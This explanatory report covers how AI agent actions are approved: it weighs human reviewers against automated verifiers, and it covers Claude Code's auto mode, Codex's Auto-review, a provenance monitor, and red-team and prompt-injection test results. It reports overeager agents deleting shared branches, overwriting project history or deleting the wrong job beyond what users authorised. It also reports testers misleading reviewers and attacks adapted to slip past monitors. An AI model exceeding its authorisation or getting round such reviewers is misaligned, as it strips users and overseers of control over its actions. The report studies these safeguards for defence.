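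Hospitals have tried something similar with drug warnings. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reviews proposals to make clinicians justify overriding a severe alert. It reports that single-site studies have shown this to be feasible in practice, which is a weaker finding than showing that it prevents errors.

People could also easily start answering the question by habit. If the bookkeeper has to type a reason for each of her 60 daily approvals, and each takes 30 seconds, she will spend half an hour a day on it. She will probably soon start typing "looks fine" or pasting the same sentence. Mitchell and colleagues reserve such questions for high-stakes moments, and cite early evidence that users dislike designs that make them rely less on AI. The firm might ask for a reason only when a payment goes to a new account or is unusually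 large. A specific question such as "How did you confirm that this supplier has changed its bank account?" would be harder to answer by habit.

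## How much do a person and a verifier catch together?

A person who reviews plans after a verifier will stop some of the harmful ones it missed, but the gain can be very small. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers, a model that reviews commands blocked 89.0% of the dangerous ones by itself. Adding every command that a person blocked would have raised this to only 89.6%.

### The arithmetic of two checks

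Suppose the verifier stops every plan that fails and a person reviews the rest. A harmful plan then runs only if both of them miss it:

share of harmful plans that run = verifier's miss rate × person's miss rate on the plans the verifier missed

For example, the firm's agent writes 1,000 plans, of which 20 are harmful. The verifier catches 18 of the 20, so its miss rate is 10%. It also stops 1% of the 980 good plans, or about 10. The bookkeeper then sees about 972 plans, 2 of which are harmful.

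The verifier alone would let 2 of the 20 harmful plans through. If the bookkeeper catches half of those that reach her, the share of harmful plans that runs is 10% × 50% = 5%, or 1 of the 20. If she relaxes when she sees the word "validated" and catches only a tenth, the share is 10% × 90% = 9%, or 1.8 of the 20. She would then review nearly 5,000 validated plans, on average, to stop one harmful one.

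Catching half is realistic for people who are paying attention. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted and disagreed with 10% of the correct assessments. At those rates, the bookkeeper would stop about one of the two harmful plans, along with 97 good ones. She might well do worse, because about a quarter of the ratings in that study had a planted error, which gave the experts reason to look closely.

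### Why her usual miss rate is the wrong number

The second rate in the formula covers only the plans that the verifier missed. A firm is more likely to know how often the bookkeeper misses harmful plans overall. It can use that figure instead only if the misses are independent, meaning that she is just as likely to miss a harmful plan the verifier missed as one it caught.

Suppose the verifier misses 2 of 20 harmful plans, or 10%, and a human reviewer would miss 6 of the 20, or 30%, if she reviewed them all herself. The two plans that get past the verifier may be unusually subtle. If she catches only one of them, 5% of the harmful plans will run, rather than the 3% predicted by multiplying the two miss rates.

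The person and the verifier miss some of the same errors when they rely on the same evidence. If both judge an invoice by the supplier's name, a fraudster who uses a listed name fools both. But they have different evidence about the payment for the broken chairs, because the owner knows about the phone call and the verifier doesn't.

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 people and four AI models whether photographs of the kind used in civil disputes, including receipts and damaged goods, were real or AI-generated. People's errors were largely uncorrelated with the models' errors, while the models tended to make the same mistakes as each other. A person may therefore add more to a model's check than a second model would. But uncorrelated errors help little if both checks are poor. On images from one of the strongest generators, the models detected an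 average of 5.9% of the fakes, and people were right 48.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

People may also treat agreement with an AI as a second, independent confirmation when both are relying on the same facts. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) works out what this mistake costs when a person combines her own estimate with an AI's. In slightly simplified notation, her expected error is

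1/T + 2S/T²

T is the total weight of the evidence: what was known beforehand, what the person adds and what the AI adds. S is the weight of the evidence that the person and the AI have in common. Suppose the three parts of T have weights of 1, 1 and 4:

- The AI alone has an expected error of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20.
- If the person's evidence is all new, S is 0 and the pair's error is 1/6, or about 0.17.
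- If the AI already has all of the person's evidence, S is 1 and the pair's error is 1/6 + 2/36, or about 0.22.

In the last case, the person makes the result worse than the AI's alone because she counts the same evidence twice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) extends the analysis to yes-or-no judgements. The pair, the person alone or the AI alone can be the most accurate, depending on the AI's accuracy and how much its evidence overlaps with the person's.

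So if the verifier has compared the supplier's name with the list, the bookkeeper adds nothing by reading the name again. She could catch more by calling the supplier or checking that the goods arrived.

### Rare problems are easier to miss

In the example, 1 plan in 50 is harmful before the check and 1 in 486 afterwards. A better verifier would make harmful plans even rarer, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear.

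*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) drew attention to this problem in tasks such as looking for knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms. In an artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

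*The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) looked at much rarer targets. Players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. These frequencies are for each kind of item, so a player could see illegal items fairly often and still miss the unusual ones. Similarly, a bookkeeper who is good at spotting duplicate invoices may miss a type of fraud she has seen only once.

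The effect seems to occur because people become less willing to object. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. The bookkeeper might therefore notice that an invoice looks odd and still decide it is probably fine.

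These laboratory results may overstate the problem for her. The shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, and few approvers get such prompt feedback. Caruso and colleagues also found signs that small studies with striking results were overrepresented. But most of the comparisons used targets that appeared 2–5% of the time, and the shift grew as targets became rarer, so it could be larger at 1 in 486. All of this research concerns searching images, which is a different task from reading a plan.

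*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn. Planting known errors is one possible remedy, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases led to no more cancer detections than having two people read each image.

### When an aid raises no alarm

An approver may also pay less attention because the plan has already passed an automated check. The closest evidence comes from mammography, where software marks suspicious areas on an image and a person decides whether to call the patient back for more tests.

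Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, set out to measure how often people fail when the software has failed, which is the second rate in the formula. They chose 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, and deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's marks and 19 others saw them without. The table shows the share of decisions about cancers in which readers called the patient back:

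| Software's output | Readers with the marks | Readers without the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| No marks at all | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably impossible to see. With those excluded, the figures for unmarked cancers were still far apart, at 33% with the software and 54% without it.

Some of the gap may come from differences between the two groups, because Alberdi and colleagues couldn't assign readers at random. The readers with the software were 9 points behind even on correctly marked cancers. But they were further behind on unmarked cancers, by 25 points, as one would expect if a lack of marks reassured them.

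They had reason to feel reassured. In earlier evaluations, the software had marked about 90% of cancers and placed about two marks on every case, so an image with no marks was usually healthy. Validated plans are even safer in the example, where 485 out of 486 are harmless. Relaxing is reasonable given those odds, but it removes most of the benefit of asking a person.

How the software reports its result also matters. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) had 152 people with no medical training look for cancer in 300 mammograms, 10% of which showed cancer. Some people saw a message only when the software suspected cancer, while the others saw a message on every image, such as "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Absent". Those who saw a message on every image missed more cancers and relied more on the software, but false alarms didn't differ between the groups. People missed the fewest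 cancers when a definite "Cancer Present" appeared only on suspicious images.

A "validated" label on every plan works much like "Cancer Absent" on every mammogram, which is another reason to list what the verifier checked instead of giving an overall verdict. Patterson and Kunar didn't test such a list, and their participants weren't professionals, so the firm would need to test one itself using plans with planted errors.

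### Setting the alarm for the pair

In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) showed that the setting with the best balance between a verifier's own misses and false alarms isn't the best one for the verifier and the person together. Developers usually look for that balance when they tune a verifier. Sorkin and Woods studied control rooms and aircraft cockpits, where an alarm prompts a person to look at the evidence and decide what to do. They modelled the alarm and the person as two imperfect detectors whose errors are partly correlated. The results depended heavily on how the alarm's threshold interacted with the person's response to alarms.

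The following invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose the bookkeeper reviews only the plans that the verifier flags, and the rest run. Again, 20 of 1,000 plans are harmful:

- With a strict threshold for raising an alarm, the verifier flags 28 plans, 18 of them harmful. She has time to study each one and recognises 90% of the harmful ones, so she stops about 16.
- With a more sensitive setting, it flags 119 plans, 19 of them harmful. She has to hurry and recognises only 60%, so she stops about 11.

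The sensitive setting misses fewer harmful plans by itself but gives a worse result overall. If the bookkeeper had enough time to recognise 90% again, she would stop about 17, and the sensitive setting would be better. The right threshold therefore depends on her workload. Sorkin and Woods concluded that adjusting the alarm to workload could bring large gains.

### Do people and AI usually do better together?

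*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is a difference measured in standard deviations.

The result depended on which was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same method for different tasks:

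| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

These averages don't apply directly to plan approval. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision and could overrule the AI in either direction. In the firm's arrangement, the bookkeeper can't release a plan that the verifier has stopped, so adding her can't increase the number of harmful plans that run. She can still make the overall result worse by rejecting many good plans. The firm could also lose the benefit of adding her if it relied on her to catch problems and made the verifier less strict.

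The experiments may also underestimate what people can do with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the same 74 papers. Only 10 included conditions in which people learned the correct answers as they went along. Where people saw the AI's explanations without this feedback, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the uncertainty range included zero. None of the experiments varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast.

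This seems to conflict with the finding that feedback makes people miss more rare targets. But when nearly every plan is harmless, most feedback tells the bookkeeper she was right to approve. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people more willing to report a cancer. Telling the bookkeeper about harmful plans she approved would probably be more useful than confirming every correct approval.

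Berger and colleagues also point out that statistically combining independent judgements does reliably produce gains. Pre-commitment would make the bookkeeper's judgement more independent of the verifier's, but she would also have to review the plans that fail verification.

### What people added in 1,053 trials

Anthropic's tester study makes it possible to calculate how far people's misses overlapped with those of the classifier, the model that reviews actions in Claude Code. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, people blocked 143 and the classifier blocked 937. The classifier blocked 800 that people approved, and people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

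| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A system that blocked a command whenever either the person or the classifier did would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

People blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught (137 of 937) but only 5.2% of those it missed (6 of 116). If people's misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed were probably harder to recognise as dangerous. The testers are unlikely to have been relying on the classifier, because they were answering ordinary permission prompts, not reviewing commands that it had already passed. But six is a small number, and Anthropic doesn't report how many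 different commands it used, so a few particularly hard ones could account for much of the overlap in misses.

People who carefully review plans might add much more than these testers did. The testers had nothing at stake, and they probably had no relevant information that the classifier lacked, because each danger was visible in the command itself. Someone reviewing a plan for her own firm may know about a disputed bill or a changed deadline.

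The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of planted errors. If reviewers had caught the same share of what the classifier missed, they would have stopped 51 more commands instead of 6, bringing the combined total to 988, or 93.8%. Nobody has run such a test on plans that have already passed a verifier, so the benefit of plan approval could fall between these figures or outside them.

### Sending the person only what is unknown

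A firm could also let software settle the clear cases and ask a person only about the others. The Cumulative Consent Ledger, whose display helped people judge approval requests, has a monitor that could support this division. Hossain and colleagues designed the monitor to record every tool call and the sources of every file. A new file inherits the sources of everything the agent used to make it, even if the agent copied only part of them. For instance, a file made from raw invoice rows stays linked to them even if the agent names it report.csv.

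Before an important action, the monitor works out what the action would do and returns one of three verdicts:

- **Unknown:** the record is too incomplete to judge the action.
- **Violation:** the record is complete, and the action would break the user's restriction.
- **Allowed:** the record is complete, and the action would not break the restriction.

In the experiment, the monitor acted as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. The experiment used 24 attack tasks and 24 matching harmless ones, each run five times with each of two small language models. With the gate off, the system approved everything at the critical step, as a completely inattentive person would.

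| Agent's model | Attack runs with an unsafe effect, gate off | Attack runs with an unsafe effect, gate on | Harmless runs completed, gate off | Harmless runs completed, gate on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 of 120 | 6 of 120 | 104 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58 of 120 | 7 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

The gate prevented most of the harm but also blocked four harmless runs for each model. Much of its success came from keeping track of earlier steps. It caught 86.2% of the violations that depended on the agent's earlier actions, but only 20.0% when it had no memory of those actions. Attacks adapted to get around it were more successful, with 12 of 120 runs ending in an unsafe effect.

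In a separate test of 120 violations, the monitor identified 107, wrongly allowed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. Of 120 harmless actions, it wrongly blocked 5 and returned "unknown" for 2. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person, with a statement of what evidence is missing, instead of silently blocking them.

Applying those rates to the firm's 1,000 plans shows why this is attractive. The bookkeeper would receive about 17 plans, one of them harmful. At the 33 seconds that people took with the ledger's display, reviewing them would take her less than ten minutes, compared with about nine hours for 972 plans. The last row of this table assumes that she catches three-quarters of the harmful plans she sees, roughly what people managed with that display:

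| Arrangement | Plans she reviews | Harmful plans that run, of 20 | Good plans the software stops, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Verifier, then an attentive person | 972 | 1 | 10 |
| Verifier, then a relaxed person | 972 | 1.8 | 10 |
| Ledger monitor, with only unknowns sent to her | 17 | 1.4 | 41 |

These figures are only illustrative, because the monitor's rates come from scripted tests in which half the actions were violations. They suggest that reviewing 17 plans carefully could prevent more harm than hurrying through 972, although this monitor would also stop more good plans than the verifier in the example.

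The approach depends on a fairly complete record. When the researchers withheld part of the record from the monitor, it caught only 63.8% of the violations that built up over several steps. Blocking unknowns under these conditions reduced the share of harmless runs completed to 76.7%. Sending the unknowns to a person could let more harmless runs finish, but that person would receive more requests and might not have the missing evidence either. Nobody has yet tested how well people decide these cases.

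Sending a person only the unknowns also means nobody sees the plans the monitor wrongly allows, or those that break no rule but aren't what the owner wants. Nobody would see the payment for the broken chairs, for example, unless someone had recorded the dispute where the monitor could read it.

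## Can an automated reviewer give the approval instead?

An automated reviewer can take over most routine approvals. In Anthropic's tester study, it stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. But in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer was wrong about whether the user had agreed to the action, which is the question an approval step is meant to settle. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model decides whether to allow actions that the user would otherwise approve by hand.

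### Which actions reach the reviewer

Anthropic sorts the agent's actions into three groups:

1. **Harmless or already allowed.** Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule, such as running a program that tidies the layout of code.
2. **Edits inside the project folder.** These also run without review, because a programmer can inspect and reverse them later.
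3. **Everything else.** The reviewer decides on shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, changes to files elsewhere on the computer, and the handing over of work to another agent.

Auto mode sets aside the very broad rules that many users have written, such as one that allows every Python program. Otherwise, the commands that can do the most damage would bypass the reviewer. Rules that forbid an action or require a prompt still apply, and according to Anthropic's configuration guide they are applied before the reviewer is consulted. A user can therefore keep some decisions for herself.

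If the firm's invoice agent worked this way, it could read the invoices and draft a payment list without review. The reviewer would then decide on each payment, unless the bookkeeper had written a rule that every payment to a new account needs her approval.

### A fast stage and a slower one

The reviewer first gives a one-word answer, block or allow, without reasoning. Its instructions are to block if in doubt. Most actions pass this step and run.

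If the first answer is "block", the same model receives the same material again but has to reason step by step before it decides. Only this second answer can stop the action. The second stage can therefore remove false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage let through.

The model applies more than 20 default rules about what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing checks on shared systems, with a few exceptions for routine work. The model must also decide whether the user authorised the action, and anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't give the agent permission to change anything.

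### Why the reviewer doesn't read the agent's explanations

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's text or the tools' results. Anthropic removes the agent's text because the agent could otherwise persuade the reviewer to approve an action it should block, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed.

It removes the tool results because hidden instructions usually enter through them. The agent still reads the results, so a separate filter scans them first and adds a warning if something looks like an attempt to redirect the agent.

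Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer other combinations of inputs. When the reviewer could read the agent's text and the tool results, it did worse on real cases of agents going too far, possibly because a longer record is harder to judge. When it saw only the tool calls, it had the lowest miss rate but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

The disadvantage is that the reviewer can't tell where a value came from. An account number looks the same whether the agent copied it from a genuine invoice, copied it from a forged one or made it up. The monitor behind the Cumulative Consent Ledger does track this, so the two designs could complement each other.

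Delegation also makes review harder, because a second agent receives the first agent's instruction as if a user had written it, so everything the second agent does looks authorised. The reviewer therefore checks the instruction at the handover, when it can still compare the instruction with the user's request. It checks the second agent's actions again when the work comes back.

### What happens after a block

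A block doesn't normally interrupt the user. The agent receives the reason, along with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode stops and returns the decisions to the user. If the agent is running in the background with nobody to ask, the process ends.

A false alarm therefore usually leads to one extra attempt. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll firm Gusto since mid-May 2026 included a block, but it doesn't report how many of those blocks were correct.

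The limits catch an agent that keeps trying after being blocked, but they don't help when the reviewer approves a harmful action the first time. Anthropic has since added a category for sending private data outside, which the reviewer is designed never to approve, even if the user asks. To send it anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### Misses and misread consent

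In March 2026, Anthropic reported the reviewer's error rates on three sets of actions:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. For example, one user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a piece of code, and the agent deleted the copies on the shared server. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job whose name looked most similar.

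With the second stage, the reviewer blocks far fewer harmless actions but lets more harmful ones through. At these rates, if 10 of 10,000 actions were harmful, it would block about 8 of them, along with about 40 harmless actions, and the other 2 harmful actions would run.

The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they don't include any harm that nobody noticed.

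In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that as general permission. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that helped more than it hurt.

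A person who answers an approval prompt settles the matter, even if she answers carelessly, whereas an automated reviewer can only infer her answer from what she has already said. The owner's instruction to "clear the supplier invoices by Friday" sounds like permission to pay for the broken chairs too. These misses therefore support Wang and colleagues' view that a direct statement of intent is better than a model's inference, although a better model might have noticed that the request was too vague.

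### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released a similar feature for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, and a request for approval arises only when it needs to do something outside it. With Auto-review switched on, a second agent answers these requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI:

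- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713.
- Of the 7 that it refused, 4 led the agent to a safer method and 3 ended with a question to the user.

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, compared with 3 times with Auto-review. Most of this reduction came from the sandbox, which made review unnecessary for 93% of the actions.

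The two companies made different choices about what their reviewers see, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation explains:

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's messages to the user** | Hidden from the reviewer | Visible |
| **Agent's private reasoning** | Hidden | Hidden |
| **Tool results** | Hidden | Visible where relevant |
| **Agent stops after** | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

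Codex's reviewer can see where an account number came from, but the agent's messages or hidden text in a document could also influence its decision. Hiding this material from the reviewer worked better in Anthropic's tests, but those tests used Anthropic's own model and cases, so hiding it might not be best for Codex.

Codex users can try to overrule a refusal by approving that exact action for one more attempt. The reviewer takes that approval into account but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of decision. After a refusal, the person's approval is therefore necessary but not sufficient, much as it is when a verifier checks an amended plan.

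Auto-review approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks requests that users would approve, but it is weaker evidence that its approvals are right, because people also approve some harmful requests. In synthetic tests, it refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by three kinds of prompt injection. The prompt injection figure falls to 90.2% when the test includes deleting and tampering with data, although Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious.

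They also warn that the feature does not guarantee security. Testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands. Harmful actions inside the sandbox never reach the reviewer, and a model deliberately hiding its aims could write a request that looked harmless.

### From an option to the default

Auto mode began as a research preview for customers on Claude's Team plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. Enterprise customers still had to switch it on then. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on the same three plans the following week. In Codex, by contrast, the user was still the default reviewer as of May 2026, according to OpenAI.

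Anthropic justifies the change by saying that auto mode matched or outperformed manual approval on every measure the company tested. Its best-known evidence is a study with 1,053 testers. It also commissioned two outside security tests.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks and shared some of them with Anthropic, which then strengthened the reviewer. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. The miss rate over both sets fell from 12% to 7%, but this includes the attacks Anthropic was able to study. If the original also missed 12% of the unseen set, the new version would miss about 8% of it.

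Trajectory Labs tested whole products against 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each:

| Product and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode (three models) | 0% |
| Claude Code, no permission checks (average) | 0.09% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |

Almost no attacks on Claude Code succeeded with its reviewer on, but almost none succeeded without permission checks either, so the results are weak evidence of how well the reviewer works. In Codex, the attack success rate was more than two-thirds lower with Auto-review than with full access. Full access also removes the sandbox, however, so the difference can't all be attributed to the reviewer. The test left out both companies' own browser safeguards, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published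 the results.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database.

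Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and this matters a good deal. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the software flagged auto mode sessions three times as often:

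| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |

Auto mode would then have caused slightly more harm, even though a smaller share of its flagged sessions was harmful. These session numbers are invented, and Anthropic doesn't report the real ones. If the software flagged both kinds of session equally often, auto mode caused less than half as much of the harm that the software detects.

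Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. Anthropic had advised people to keep reviewing high-stakes work by hand, so the manual sessions may have included more work on live systems, where serious harm is easier to cause. But auto mode is meant for long tasks, which give an agent more chances to do harm, so comparing by session would make auto mode look worse.

Even a fair comparison might not show that the reviewer has better judgement than people. Some of the harm under manual approval may have come from commands that ran without a prompt because users had set broad rules allowing them. Auto mode would have reviewed those commands.

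The comparison gives some evidence that auto mode is no more dangerous than manual approval as people actually use it. To measure the difference, Anthropic would need to randomly assign users to the two modes and count harmful actions in all their sessions or a random sample of them.

### Predicting what the user would say

A reviewer could also learn from a user's past decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, using requests to share personal data, such as giving a passport number to a travel service. Their system is the one Wang and colleagues cite as having 85.1% accuracy.

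In one study, 205 people recruited online each decided on 20 imagined requests. They could agree or refuse, either permanently or just for that occasion. They gave permanent permission for 55.6% of the data in entertainment tasks but only 22.2% in financial ones. Their answers also depended on how sensitive the data was and how much they cared about privacy. Most people were fairly consistent, and many answered much as others did.

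Wu and colleagues used these patterns in two ways. They gave a language model a description of the person and some of that person's earlier decisions. They also used a method like those shops use to recommend products, which looked for people with similar answers, and gave its most confident predictions to the language model.

The 85.1% is an average over all requests. On the 25.9% of requests where the system was most confident, its accuracy was 94.4%, so it could decide those and leave the rest to the user. Without earlier decisions to learn from, its accuracy was 66.9%. People had agreed to 69% of the requests in the test, so approving every request would have been slightly more accurate, but it would have shared everything people wanted to keep private. With decisions from just one to four earlier tasks, the system's accuracy rose to 77.7%.

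The full system still granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. The test was also easier than real use because it included only permanent decisions. On average, more than half of people's answers applied to only one occasion, which suggests that they often wanted to be asked again.

A deeper problem with learning from people's decisions is that the decisions may be poor. Everyone in the study made at least one inappropriate choice, and sharing too much was more common than sharing too little. When people wrongly believed that a service needed some data, they shared it 78% of the time. A reviewer that predicted their decisions perfectly would repeat those mistakes. Claude Code's reviewer avoids some of this by applying rules instead of imitating the user, but it then has to work out what the user wants from a few messages.

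### Limiting what an agent can reach

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, responded to Anthropic's announcement on August 8, 2026. He agrees that approval fatigue is real and thinks auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He also described one kind of attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if someone misled the agent.

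AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* takes a similar position. It recommends starting with fixed controls outside the agent that determine which tools, operations and data the agent can use. These controls still apply when the language model misjudges a request or is manipulated into ignoring an instruction, so an agent without access to a database can't delete it.

However, fixed limits take work to maintain. Anthropic argues that sandboxes need new settings for every new ability, and that tasks involving the internet often break the isolation. Some tasks also require dangerous access. An agent that pays invoices must be able to send money, so no limit can remove the risk entirely. The firm could still give it a separate bank account that holds only 10,000 and can pay only approved account numbers. A mistake by the reviewer would then cost much less, even if nobody noticed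 it in time.

Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, also favours narrow permissions. He told The Register that people who approve agents' actions do it well at first but soon do it poorly, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. Amazon combines fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and narrower permissions for each task.

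Brandwine has also seen agents get stuck on a destructive method, such as deleting a database to upgrade it. Refusing permission just makes the agent look for another way to delete it. He says that explaining that the deletion would disrupt a live service works much better, which supports returning a reason with each block.

Brandwine wants "accountability end to end" instead of constant approvals. Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the records show that an agent acted and on whose behalf. Whoever deployed the agent is responsible for what it does, even if they didn't approve each step.

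This is fairer than blaming a tired approver, provided the person who deploys the agent also controls its permissions. It works less well when a company switches on an automated reviewer by default. If the bookkeeper never changed a setting, she hasn't really decided to let a model approve payments, and the firm should make that decision for her explicitly.

### Which approvals stay with a person

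None of these companies has given up human approval entirely. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. AWS wants a person to make the final decision when an agent would change valuable live data, start a financial transaction or send sensitive information externally, but it warns against requiring approval for routine actions too, because of approval fatigue. After a series of outages, Amazon began requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted code, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

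The team that develops Claude Code divides the work in a similar way. A model sorts each code change by risk, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of Anthropic's account. Low-risk changes that pass the automated checks need no human approval, medium-risk changes need approval from one person, and high-risk changes need it from two. Between June and September 2026, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it later had to reverse fell by over 40%. The team changed other checks as well, so the sorting may not explain the improvement.

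If the model that sorts the changes rates a dangerous one as low-risk, no one may look at it before release. The team therefore has a second model check whether a change needs human review after all. The team also requires human approval for changes to some parts of the code, regardless of the rating.

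## When should an agent ask, and when must it ask again?

An agent should ask for approval when the harm a reviewer is likely to prevent is worth more than the interruption. For an action that nobody can undo, it should ask if

chance of harm × loss × chance that the reviewer catches it > cost of interrupting

Suppose 0.2% of the firm's payments to new accounts are fraudulent, each fraud costs 5,000, and the bookkeeper catches half of the fraudulent payments she reviews. Asking her saves an average of 0.002 × 5,000 × 0.5 = 5 per payment. If her time and the delay cost 1 per request, asking is worthwhile.

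If approval fatigue cuts her catch rate to 5%, the saving falls to 0.002 × 5,000 × 0.05 = 0.50, half the cost of asking. In Anthropic's test, people blocked about that share of dangerous commands late in a session. With these figures, asking saves money only if she catches more than 10% of frauds.

This doesn't make it safe to send the payments without asking. An unreviewed payment has an expected loss of 10, and a tired reviewer lowers it only to 9.50. The firm would do better to send the reviewer fewer requests, or to hold payments to new accounts for a day so that it can still cancel them.

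The rule also treats one large loss like many small ones with the same total. A firm with 20,000 in the bank can survive twenty losses of 1,000 spread over several years, but a single loss of 20,000 could put it out of business. The firm should have a person review any payment that large, even if fraud is very unlikely.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

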